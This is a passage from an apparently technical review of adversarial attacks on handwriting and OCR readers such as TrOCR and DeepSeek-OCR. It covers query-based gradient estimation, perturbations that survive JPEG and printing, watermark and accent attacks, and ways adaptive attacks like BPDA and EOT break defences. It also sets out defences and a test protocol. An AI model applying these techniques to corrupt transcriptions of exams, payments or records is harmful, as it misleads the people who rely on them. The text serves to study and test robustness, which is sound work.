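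Song and Shmatikov's perturbations for Tesseract didn't work on GOCR or on an older version of Tesseract, both of which cut a line into separate characters before reading it. They also failed on OCRopus, although it is a neural network that reads whole lines, because it first turns every pixel pure black or pure white, which removes nearly all of a faint perturbation.

Similar preprocessing may matter as much as similar weights when an attack is transferred from one model to another. TrOCR is unusual in squashing each line into a square, so a perturbation computed on a model that keeps the line's proportions would lose fine horizontal detail when TrOCR resizes the image. Sun and colleagues consider transfer unreliable for specialised document-reading models, partly because building a substitute model takes a large labelled collection. That reason hardly applies to TrOCR, since the attacker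 can download a closely related model.

### Estimating the gradient from repeated queries

An attacker who can submit many images can estimate the target model's gradient. The obvious way is to brighten and then darken each pixel in turn and compare the two results. This takes two queries per pixel, or 432,000 queries per gradient for a line image of 1,800 by 120 pixels.

Sun and colleagues change all the pixels at once instead. They draw a random pattern u, add a little of it to the image, subtract the same amount, and see which version does more damage. Repeating this with q patterns gives the estimate

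ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ [L(x + huᵢ) − L(x − huᵢ)] / (2h) · uᵢ

Here h is the strength of the pattern and L is a loss that the attacker can compute from the output. If the output matches 80% of the clean transcription after adding a pattern and 86% after subtracting it, adding the pattern changes the output more, so the attack moves the image in that direction.

Sun and colleagues point out that the number of queries per step doesn't depend on the size of the image. But the accuracy of the gradient estimate does. With q patterns and n pixels, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(q/(q + n)), even if every query gives a perfect measurement. For the 216,000 pixels of our line, four patterns give a cosine of 0.004 and eighty give 0.02. Reaching 0.5 takes about 72,000 patterns, or 144,000 queries.

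Attackers can get around this by searching over fewer numbers. If they divide the line into 400 blocks and choose one brightness change for each, eighty patterns give a perturbation whose cosine with the best blocky perturbation is about 0.4. But a blocky perturbation is weaker than one that can change each pixel separately. Sun and colleagues list searches of this type as future work.

Attacks are also harder when a service returns only text. Almost any change to the image shifts a confidence score slightly, but the transcription usually stays exactly the same. If two test versions of an image produce the same transcription, they give the same loss, and the attacker learns nothing from the two queries. The test patterns therefore have to be strong enough to change at least one character and to survive being saved as a file.

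### The attack on DeepSeek-OCR

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues tested an attack on DeepSeek-OCR that used only the text the model returned, although its weights are public. They allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel and saved every image as a JPEG of quality 95 before the model read it. Each page took at most 181 queries, with one for the clean transcription and then up to 20 rounds of nine. In each round, eight queries tested four patterns in both directions and the ninth checked the result.

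None of the nine pages in their pilot met the threshold for success, and no targeted run produced the text they wanted.

The most dramatic result came from a demonstration page left out of the count. The transcription grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411 because the model got stuck repeating a passage. Its similarity to the clean transcription fell to 0.0571, so even this page narrowly missed the 0.05 threshold for success. About 1,000 characters still matched, and at these text lengths success required about 880 or fewer.

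Beerens and Higham measured attacks on TrOCR by character error rate (CER) against the clean transcription. By that measure, the page scores at least 2.5, because deleting the surplus text alone would take 19,636 edits. An attack can therefore score zero out of nine on Sun and colleagues' threshold and still do a lot of damage.

It's less clear that the search caused that damage. Once the test patterns give any signal, the first step of Sun and colleagues' optimiser moves nearly every pixel by about 7.7 grey levels, almost the maximum allowed. A gradient estimated from four patterns barely points towards the true one, so this step adds something close to random noise, more than three times as strong as the largest perturbation in the main TrOCR test. Sun and colleagues planned to compare their attack with plain noise, blur and compression, and to run a clean page ten times to see how much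 the output varies without an attack, but they had finished neither when they posted the paper.

The budget of 181 queries is also tiny for this method, and a patient attacker could spend thousands unless the service limits them.

### Arabic letters and pen strokes

Two studies from 2026 tested black-box attacks on handwriting, though neither used line images.

El Khayati, Semma and colleagues (2026), in *Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition*, attacked four small convolutional networks that identify single Arabic letters. They trained each network separately on each of two collections, giving eight models. Pixle, an attack that repeatedly rearranges pixels within the image, succeeded on 99–100% of the letters against six models and 94% against a seventh. It succeeded on only 11% against the eighth, a SqueezeNet, but on 100% against the SqueezeNet trained on the other collection.

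Random noise, however, did nearly as well. On the collection with the smaller images, it succeeded between 90% and 96% of the time. Two of the networks fell from 95% accuracy to about 3.5%, roughly what a model would score by always answering with the same one of Arabic's 28 letters. El Khayati and colleagues call the changes almost imperceptible but don't report their sizes, so readers can't tell whether the noise was quite strong or the classifiers were very fragile.

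They also computed FGSM and PGD perturbations on a fifth network and transferred them to the target networks. On the larger collection, accuracy fell from 98% to 85% for one target but from 92% to 4% for another. These networks handled noise poorly anyway, so the gap may have little to do with transfer.

Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, worked with recorded pen movements. They computed perturbations on one convolutional network and gave each result once to other models, with no second try. These are the accuracies before and after C&W:

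| Characters | Network used to compute the attack | Another convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.9% → 0.7% | 98.8% → 93.9% | 98.2% → 97.1% |
| Capital letters | 98.1% → 4.1% | 97.5% → 95.6% | 95.5% → 93.4% |
| Small letters | 97.1% → 6.0% | 97.7% → 96.9% | 94.8% → 93.8% |
| Chinese characters | 95.0% → 0.7% | 94.8% → 74.4% | 96.3% → 93.0% |

The C&W attack made the network it was computed on fail almost completely but had little effect on the transformer, whose accuracy stayed at 93% or higher. Tamura and colleagues attribute this poor transfer to C&W's search for the smallest perturbation that works, which also makes its results fragile when an image is saved. They ran the attack without its optional safety margin, which would probably have helped.

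On the Chinese characters, the second convolutional network, which is very similar to the first, lost 20 points while the transformer lost three. This hints that attacks may transfer better between similar models, which matters for anyone with a privately trained TrOCR because a further-trained copy is even closer to the original. The evidence is weak, though, since the other three rows show little difference between the similar network and the transformer.

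Tamura and colleagues' own attack did transfer, cutting the transformer's accuracy to between 48% and 69%. It inserts points into parts of the recording that matter little to the classifier and deletes points from parts that matter a lot.

That attack has no real counterpart for TrOCR. Adding a point halfway along a pen stroke changes the recording but not the drawn line, so a model that reads images would receive nearly the same picture. Hiding a faint pattern in blank paper likewise doesn't work on a pen recording, which has no blank paper.

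Single characters are a poor guide to TrOCR for other reasons. The Arabic networks choose one letter from a short list, and the smaller images have just 1,024 pixels. TrOCR has to get about eleven tokens right in a row, which gives an untargeted attacker more chances to cause an error, and one wrong token may cause others. But the surrounding words can help TrOCR recover a letter that a single-character network would misread. I can't tell from these studies which effect would be larger.

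### Earlier attacks on printed text

The first attack on a modern text reader was white-box. Song and Shmatikov copied Tesseract's public weights into software that could compute gradients, searched for a small perturbation that produced their chosen text, and then ran the perturbed image through the real Tesseract. Their method resembles C&W, except that it uses the model's training loss.

They also tested the attack when a program, rather than a person, reads the transcription. They perturbed images of 250 film reviews so that Tesseract would swap some words for similarly spelled ones, such as "fun" for "junk". A classifier that had correctly judged all 250 reviews as positive or negative got only 5% right afterwards. The altered reviews were often in clumsy English, but no person reads them in this setup.

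Printed pages are mostly white, so a strong perturbation looks like dirt. *FAWA* (Chen, Sun and Xu, 2020) hides the perturbation in a watermark, which readers are used to ignoring. The program first runs an ordinary attack to find which part of the page matters, then lays a grey word over that part. It changes only the pixels inside the grey letters, by up to 51 grey levels. With full access to the weights of Calamari-OCR, an open-source program that reads printed text, the attack made it output the attacker's chosen text every time.

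A plain watermark, without a computed perturbation, reduced the share of words that Calamari-OCR read correctly from 100% to 7% in the thin Courier font and to between 53% and 77% in four other fonts. The computed perturbation lets an attacker control the output text, but an ordinary stamp across the page may be enough to spoil a transcription.

Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, attacked TrOCR without using its weights. They added up to five accents and similar marks to a printed sentence, using a genetic algorithm to choose the marks and their positions. The algorithm keeps 32 candidates, combines them at random, and retains the versions that make TrOCR's output worse. Ten rounds require roughly 350 transcriptions.

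With five marks, the average number of edits needed to correct TrOCR's output rose from about zero to 12. On a 40-character sentence, that would be a CER of 30%. A few hundred queries were enough here, although they achieved little against DeepSeek-OCR. The likely reason is that five marks and five positions give only ten numbers to search over, compared with hundreds of thousands of pixels.

Unlike a faint perturbation, the marks are plainly visible, but people can still read the text. When Boucher and colleagues asked 194 people to retype marked sentences without the marks, between 93% and 98% got each one right. A stray dot or dash over a letter might attract even less attention in handwriting, where pens leave such marks anyway, but no one seems to have tried this on IAM.

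### What JPEG compression removes

JPEG files are smaller than PNG files because they discard detail that people rarely notice, such as a faint perturbation. The format divides an image into 8×8-pixel blocks and represents each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from an even tone to a fine checkerboard. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed step and rounds the result to the nearest whole number, so on blank paper any pattern weaker than half a step disappears.

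JPEG's usual rounding steps for brightness run from 1 to 12 at quality 95 and from 5 to 61 at quality 75, and are largest for fine patterns. A perturbation of 2.3 grey levels that looks like random noise has a typical strength of 2.3 in each of the 64 patterns. At quality 95, that is more than half a step for 25 of them, so a fair part of the perturbation survives. At quality 75, it is less than half a step for all 64, so only occasional stronger fluctuations survive.

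JPEG's rounding distorts the perturbation at the edges of pen strokes instead of erasing it, because the patterns there are already strong. An attack computed through TrOCR's resizing should also survive compression better than random noise, because it tends to lighten or darken several neighbouring pixels together, and JPEG preserves broad patterns better than fine ones.

Compression can add changes as well as remove them. Sun and colleagues note that the largest difference from the original may exceed the permitted 8/255 after the file is saved, so a tester has to state whether the size was measured before or after compression. The TrOCR study includes no JPEG test. With very little work, we could learn a lot about attacks on uploaded files by testing the same perturbed lines saved at JPEG qualities of 95, 85 and 75.

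### From the page to the line image

A service that accepts whole pages has to crop each line, and the attacker doesn't control exactly where it cuts. TrOCR is sensitive to this because it resizes every line image to 384×384 pixels. If the software keeps six extra rows of pixels above a line 120 pixels high, the top of the writing moves down by 18 pixels in the resized image. The encoder's patches are only 16 pixels high, so it divides the perturbation among them quite differently than it did in the attacker's tests.

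TrOCR can still read text despite such shifts in cropping, since its training lines can't all have had identical margins, but a finely tuned perturbation may stop working. An attacker who knows which program cuts the page into lines can run it first and perturb the resulting images, but then has to check that the program still cuts the finished page in the same places.

### Printing, scanning and photographing

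A student who hands in an exam on paper can't change the image's pixels directly. The student would have to scan the answer, perturb the scan, and print it, and the printed pattern would still have to survive the examiner's scanner.

Most of an adversarial perturbation would not survive printing and scanning. Many printers can only print a dot or leave the paper blank, so they imitate grey by spacing the dots. At 600 printed dots per inch and 300 scanned pixels per inch, each scanned pixel covers four dots, which allows five shades. Showing a difference of a single grey level takes about 256 dots, or 8×8 scanned pixels, and any finer detail at that contrast is lost among the dots. The scanner also adds noise, and the angle of the page varies slightly between scans.

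A phone photograph is even harder to predict because the page is slightly tilted and bent, one side is dimmer than the other, the focus varies, and the phone usually saves the image as a JPEG. I know of no test of TrOCR that includes any of these effects.

Song and Shmatikov printed a perturbed image of the word "Superiority" on A4 paper and scanned it at 72 dots per inch, and Tesseract read it as "inferiority". The perturbation was about five times as large as in their purely digital attacks and made the word visibly noisy. They show only this one success and give no success rate. They describe printing as a general obstacle because Tesseract rejects images that it rates as too noisy. In their test on 500 word images, it rejected more images as the perturbation grew stronger.

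TrOCR has no such refusal built in. It transcribes whatever it receives, so an attacker could use a larger perturbation than Tesseract would accept.

### Making a perturbation sturdier, and what it costs

To get their word through the scanner, Song and Shmatikov computed the perturbation on copies of the image at different scales. This is an instance of a general method called *expectation over transformation*. At each step, the attacker makes k altered copies of the current image, each with a random change tᵢ such as a small rotation, a shifted crop or some blur, and averages their gradients:

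g = (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

Averaging cancels out pixel changes that help the attack on one crop and hurt it on the next, leaving those that work for most copies. Each step takes k times as much computation, which is manageable for an attacker who has the weights, but a black-box attacker has to make more queries to the model.

The perturbation also has to be larger. In the earlier example with two pixels, the shortest change that brought "now" level with "not" had a length of 1/50. Suppose n altered versions of the image each need a change of that length, in directions all at right angles to one another. The shortest perturbation that works for every version is then √n times as long, so four versions double the length and 25 make it five times as long, the same increase as for the printed word. If the directions partly agree, the increase is smaller.

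Beerens and Higham's successful targeted perturbations were around 0.7 grey levels. Tesseract's factor of five, which may not apply to TrOCR, would raise that to about 3.5, a level that people looking at photographs sometimes noticed. Beerens and Higham's largest untargeted perturbations would grow from 2.3 to more than 11, which is likely to show on smooth white paper. A perturbation of 3.5 grey levels would still be too faint for a printer unless it consisted of broad patches.

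Visible marks may work better than invisible perturbations when the attack has to go through paper. Boucher and colleagues suggest that a legal team could add small marks to the documents it has to disclose, so that the other side's software misreads them and a search fails to find them. The marks are solid ink, which printers and scanners are built to reproduce. As far as I can tell, nobody has published a test of this on paper with TrOCR, but the attack doesn't need the precision that a faint perturbation loses in printing and scanning.

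## Defending a handwriting reader and testing the defence

No one appears to have measured how well any defence protects TrOCR on handwritten lines. Beerens and Higham suggest adapting existing defences, including adversarial training, but didn't test any. They also quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who observed that researchers quickly break most defences published at leading conferences. Sun and colleagues leave defences for DeepSeek-OCR to future work.

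Anyone deploying TrOCR therefore has to rely on evidence from other models. A defence may increase errors on unperturbed images, and it may fail against an *adaptive attack*, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

### Rounding, compressing or smoothing the image

The defences that need the least computation change the image before TrOCR reads it. Saving the image as a low-quality JPEG removes much of a faint perturbation from its blank areas. Smoothing replaces each pixel with a local average, which reduces independent noise to a third of its strength when taken over 3×3 pixels.

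A mild blur probably adds little protection, because a perturbation computed through TrOCR's resizing is already optimized to survive averaging. The blur probably wouldn't cause many more errors on clean images, since TrOCR's training included blurred and downscaled lines. An attacker who knows about the blur can include it in the gradient calculation with almost no extra computation, because each blurred pixel is a weighted sum of nearby pixels.

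Rounding is harder for the attacker to deal with. Suppose the defence uses *binarisation*, turning every pixel below grey level 160 black and every other pixel white. A pixel at 158 becomes black, and so would one at 157.9 or 158.1. The gradient for that pixel is therefore zero, even though brightening it by two levels would turn it white.

*Backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA) gets around this. If g is the defence and f the reader, the chain rule gives

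∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)ᵀ ∇_z L(f(z), y), where z = g(x)

Here J_g is the matrix of the defence's slopes, and for binarisation it is zero almost everywhere. The attacker runs the real defence to get z, but in the backward calculation replaces J_g with the slopes of a smooth function that behaves similarly. The simplest choice is a function that leaves the image unchanged, so the gradient for z serves as the gradient for x. This gradient is only approximate, but it often points in a useful direction.

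Binarisation removes most of an attacker's changes to a line image but greatly enlarges the ones that remain. As a rough estimate, if 10% of the pixels in an 1,800 by 120 image lie on the edges of strokes, with brightness spread evenly between ink at 80 and paper at 240, an attacker limited to changes of two grey levels could flip about 540 pixels between black and white. If half of those flips help the attack, making only those would give TrOCR a perturbation with more than four times the Euclidean length of a two-level change to every pixel.

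Binarisation would also probably raise the error on clean images at first, because TrOCR was trained on IAM scans with 256 grey levels and faint strokes may disappear.

Other defences crop or resize each image by a random amount, so the attacker can't know what the model will receive. Attackers can counter this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random versions of the image and also helps attacks survive scanning. According to *TopoReformer*, three earlier defences for image classifiers that relied on randomness or image transformations fell to nearly 0% accuracy under EOT. Randomness also means that the same scan may produce different transcriptions on different days, which is a problem for exam marking or archives.

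An organisation that creates its own documents can also use perturbations to help a model read them. In work on the FAWA watermark attack, Chen and colleagues computed perturbations inside a watermark with the correct text as the target. Calamari-OCR then read every word correctly, although a plain watermark had caused many errors. This could protect an office's own stamped letters, but not the images it receives from strangers.

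### Cleaning the image with a second network

The most relevant test of a cleaning network is *TopoReformer*, from November 2025. Its main part is an *autoencoder*, which compresses an image into a short vector and rebuilds it from that vector. The vector can't hold every pixel, so an autoencoder trained only on clean text should keep the letters and lose the perturbation.

*TopoReformer* adds a second aim, which is to preserve the structure of the data. It borrows this from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies properties such as connections and holes that survive stretching and bending. The training loss is

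L = L_rec + λ · (½‖A_X[π_X] − A_Z[π_X]‖² + ½‖A_Z[π_Z] − A_X[π_Z]‖²)

L_rec measures how much the rebuilt images differ from the originals, and λ sets the weight of the rest of the loss. A_X holds the distances between the images in a training batch, and A_Z holds the distances between their vectors. π_X and π_Z select the distances that matter for the structure, such as those at which separate groups join.

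Suppose a batch has three images, with A and B 2 apart, B and C 3 apart, and A and C 4 apart. As the permitted distance grows, A and B join at 2 and C joins them at 3, so the distance of 4 doesn't join any groups. If the autoencoder's vectors put A and B 2 apart, B and C 5 apart, and A and C 4 apart, the first term in the brackets is ½(0² + 2²) = 2. Among the vectors, the groups join at 2 (A and B) and 4 (A and C). Both distances match those between the images, so the second term is zero.

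*TopoReformer* justifies this design by citing the continuity of strokes and loops in letters. But the loss compares whole images with each other, so it doesn't directly measure whether an "o" keeps its hole.

The experiments on printed words used FAWA. In the table, attack success means that the reader output the attacker's text:

| Reader | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Characters correct, undefended | Characters correct, defended |
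|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 100% | 78.8% | 48.1% | 71.0% |
| Rosetta | 99.8% | 44.1% | 69.7% | 86.0% |
| STAR-Net | 98.9% | 65.2% | 74.5% | 79.8% |
| RARE | 99.9% | 87.7% | 51.3% | 65.2% |
| TRBA | 99.8% | 60.8% | 46.7% | 80.3% |

The defence helped every reader, but the attack still succeeded more than 40% of the time on each of them. None of the five is a transformer like TrOCR, though RARE and TRBA use a form of attention in an older kind of decoder.

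The perturbations in this test also seem to have been ordinary FAWA ones, computed without accounting for the defence. Targeted attacks are fragile, so almost any change to the image might have spoiled them. Running the same images through a simple blur would show how much of the improvement needs a trained autoencoder. A plain watermark would be another useful control.

TopoReformer would be difficult to use on handwriting. It didn't work on whole words, so its developers cut each word into characters, cleaned them one at a time and put the word back together. Joined handwriting often has no clear place to cut. We also don't know how much accuracy a text reader would lose on unattacked images. *TopoReformer* reports almost no loss on unattacked handwritten digits (MNIST) and letters (EMNIST), with accuracies of about 98% and 94%, but it gives no such results for the five word readers.

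The adaptive attacks used only these digits and letters. For those tests, TopoReformer included a further network that adjusts the cleaned image to suit the classifier, which the word experiments left out. These are the attack success rates:

| Attack | Digits, undefended | Digits, defended | Letters, undefended | Letters, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOT | 99.1% | 9.2% | 97.7% | 28.3% |
| BPDA | 99.6% | 81.1% | 95.3% | 84.5% |
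| EOT and BPDA | 99.7% | 36.6% | 98.7% | 44.3% |

*TopoReformer* interprets the low success of EOT as a sign that the defence does more than hide gradients, but the last row makes this hard to accept. An attacker who can combine EOT and BPDA can also use BPDA alone, so a well-tuned combination should do at least as well. It did much worse, which suggests the combined attack was poorly tuned. The best estimate of the defence's weakness is therefore the success rate of BPDA alone, 81% on digits and 84% on letters, and a better attack might succeed more often.

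The cleaning networks are neural networks, so an attacker with their weights should also be able to attack more directly, by backpropagating through the whole system without any approximation. *TopoReformer* doesn't report this test separately. It would be the first attack to try against a similar defence for TrOCR.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the reader itself. It trains the model on perturbed images together with their correct text:

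min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖Δx‖ ≤ ε‖x‖} L(f_θ(x + Δx), y) ]

The inner part finds the perturbation within the limit ε that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to minimize the average of these worst-case losses. E means the average over the training lines x and their texts y. In practice the program can't find the true maximum, so it uses an attack such as PGD to approximate it.

The compute needed for adversarial training depends mainly on the number of attack steps. With ten PGD steps, each training line needs ten gradients for the attack and one for the weights, which is eleven times the usual work. For IAM's 6,161 training lines, that is about 68,000 gradients per pass through the data, which is manageable. Repeating TrOCR's first training stage this way would take about 7.5 billion gradients per pass. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Analysis and Generation* (2021),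 a survey, describes a version that needs less compute because it reuses perturbations and updates the weights during the attack steps.

Feeding TrOCR's decoder the correct earlier tokens, as in ordinary training, keeps the computation for adversarial training manageable, but it does not train the model to recover from wrong tokens caused by a perturbation. Including such errors would require decoding the line token by token after each attack step. If the output then gained or lost a token, it could no longer be compared with the correct text position by position. Randomly replacing some earlier tokens, as in the training of DAN, a whole-page reader, might be a partial substitute that takes little computation.

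Adversarial training often makes a model less accurate on ordinary images. No one has published the size of this effect for TrOCR, but a rise of one percentage point in CER on these images would add an average of one error per two 50-character lines.

Bungert and colleagues describe a proof that for any fixed design of a common type of network, there is a set of training data on which no network of that design is both accurate and stable. A larger network can be both on the same data. The proof uses specially constructed data, so it gives some reason for caution but doesn't show that handwriting causes this problem for TrOCR.

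An attacker can respond to adversarial training with a larger perturbation than the model trained on, or with a different kind of change. *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples* (2021) shows how much the second response can reduce accuracy. Websites use CAPTCHAs to keep out automated visitors, so here the perturbations protect the site from the machine reader. An adversarially trained ResNet50 classifier reached 96.18% accuracy in training but only 3.96% on CAPTCHAs that combined perturbations with altered backgrounds and colours. Another, VGG19, fell from 89.82% to 2.21%. The changes were visible and the classifiers older, but adversarial training against faint perturbations probably wouldn't protect TrOCR from added accents or watermarks either.

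"Adversarial" has other meanings in research on reading text, which makes it easy to overestimate the evidence:

- *BusiNet* (2022) does use PGD in training, but to help a program find text in noisy business documents. Resisting attackers wasn't the aim.
- *Handwriting Recognition in Low-resource Scripts using Adversarial Learning* (2018) makes training examples harder by deforming them, to cope with the variety of real handwriting. On IAM, the benefit shrank as the amount of training data grew.
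- Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ArmorOCR*, trained a general vision-language model on text that people can read but machines often miss, such as mirrored words or letters made of dots. Its accuracy rose from 29.8% to 57.1% overall and from 36.7% to 46.7% on handwriting. The handwriting figures fit a category of 30 images, in which case the gain was three images. On handwriting in another benchmark, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 27.0%.

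None of the three tested whether its reader could resist small perturbations to handwriting.

### Comparing two different readers

A deployer can also run TrOCR alongside a different kind of reader and flag any line where they disagree. An attack on one reader often works poorly on the other, especially if the two prepare the image differently. The visible changes tested by Salaun and colleagues made Tesseract fail completely on every protected assignment. GOT-OCR2 read some assignments better than before, and although its overall character error rate rose, its overall word error rate fell slightly, from 63.3% to 61.9%. Comparing the output of Tesseract and GOT-OCR2 would have revealed that something was wrong.

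The main drawback of flagging disagreements between readers is false alarms. Preiß (2022), in *Evaluation of Ensemble Learning Techniques for handwritten OCR Improvement*, trained TrOCR and two older types of reader, including AttentionHTR, on single words from IAM. The best TrOCR run and a typical AttentionHTR run each got about 87% of words right. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 24% of clean words, and a line of eleven words would contain a disagreement 95% of the time. Real readers tend to misread the same words, so the actual disagreement rate would be lower, but still far too high for most offices.

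Allowing a few differences reduces false alarms but lets through the most harmful attacks. Changing "not" to "now" alters only one character, so it looks like an ordinary disagreement. It makes more sense to require exact agreement only where a small error matters, such as in amounts, dates and negative words.

Voting among several readers can even lower the error on clean images. In Preiß's experiments, which didn't test attacks, a vote among nine models, three of each type, got 90.7% of words right. Mixing types seems to matter more than adding models, because a vote among five TrOCR models got only 83.5%, less than the best of the five on its own. The same nine models got only 76.4% when they voted letter by letter, probably because one extra letter shifts all the letters after it.

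An informed attacker has to make both readers output the same wrong text. With the weights of both, the attacker can add their losses and look for one perturbation that works on each. If the two readers need equally long changes at right angles to each other, the combined perturbation is only about 40% longer than either change alone, but making the two texts match exactly is harder. An untargeted attack would usually produce two different wrong texts and trigger the alarm, so it could create extra work for the staff but not get a false transcription past them.

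### Sending lines to a person

Human checking is the only defence here that invisible perturbations can't directly defeat, because they don't change what a person reads. However, it is hard to decide which lines to check.

Software can multiply the probabilities of TrOCR's output tokens to get a confidence score for each line, then send low-scoring lines to staff. This helps with ordinary mistakes, but an adaptive attacker can keep running the attack until the wrong text also has a high score, for example by using C&W's optional margin.

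Checking high-stakes lines is safer, as long as TrOCR's own output doesn't determine which lines count as high-stakes. Suppose an office checks every payment over £1,000. An attacker who makes TrOCR read £9,000 as £900 also avoids the check. The office should choose lines by something the image doesn't control, such as the type of document or the account.

Checking a random sample of lines also helps detect repeated attacks. If staff check 5% of all lines, they have a 64% chance of seeing at least one of 20 altered lines, but only a 5% chance of seeing a single one. They should transcribe the original image before looking at the machine's text, because it's easy to overlook a wrong "now" in a fluent sentence. Checking takes staff time, and people misread handwriting too.

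### A test protocol for a defended TrOCR

A fair test runs the same lines through TrOCR with and without the defence. The 1,861 IAM lines that Beerens and Higham attacked are a sensible choice because the results can be compared with the published attacks. All measurements should use images that have been saved as 8-bit files and reloaded.

| Test | Procedure | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CER | Read the unperturbed lines | The CER rises by more than users can accept |
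| CER against size | Run PGD at limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels | The defence only makes the attacker use a slightly larger perturbation |
| Targeted success | Choose one new word per line, including some that reverse the meaning | TrOCR still outputs the chosen word |
| Noise control | Give every pixel a change of the same size with a random sign | Random noise does nearly as much damage as the attack |
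| Adaptive attack | Include the defence in the gradient, with BPDA for rounding and EOT for randomness | The benefit of the defence largely disappears |

Sun and colleagues plan further checks that would suit TrOCR. They include very strong noise and a blank white page as examples of total failure. They also record the output's length relative to the clean transcription, the share of empty outputs, and how often the same four-token sequence repeats. These measures would distinguish a line that TrOCR misread from one on which it kept repeating the same text.

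The adaptive attack needs the most care, because a weak attack makes any defence look good. Several results should make the tester suspicious:

- More attack steps or a larger limit makes the attack less successful.
- A combined attack does worse than one of its parts, as happened with TopoReformer.
- An attack that only queries the model beats one that uses its gradients, which usually means that the defence is hiding the gradients.
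- Perturbations computed on the undefended TrOCR do more damage than those computed on the defended one.

The final score for each line should come from the attack that did the most damage, since a real attacker would choose that one. If a defence flags lines instead of correcting them, the tester should count the wrong transcriptions it accepts and the correct ones it flags.

The amount of computation is reasonable. Forty steps at four limits on all 1,861 lines take about 300,000 gradients. Averaging over ten random versions for EOT would raise that to about three million, but the tester could run this part on only 300 lines, which would take about 480,000 gradients.

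### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers attacks of this kind. Beerens and Higham quoted a 2023 draft. The final paragraph 5, as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", such as adversarial perturbations.

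Article 15 requires measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, but it doesn't prescribe a particular defence, maximum error rate or perturbation size. Providers also have to state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, includes completed robustness test reports among the evidence of compliance in its *Article 15* checklist. The results of the protocol above could form part of such a report.

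Whether the rule covers a handwriting reader depends on its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring as an example of a high-risk use, so a marking system that relies on TrOCR could fall under Article 15. A system that transcribes old letters for an archive probably wouldn't.

These obligations don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education. They will apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

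The technical standards are also late. A system that meets the EU's official standards would be legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management. Providers still have no official standard for how strong an attack a handwriting reader must withstand.
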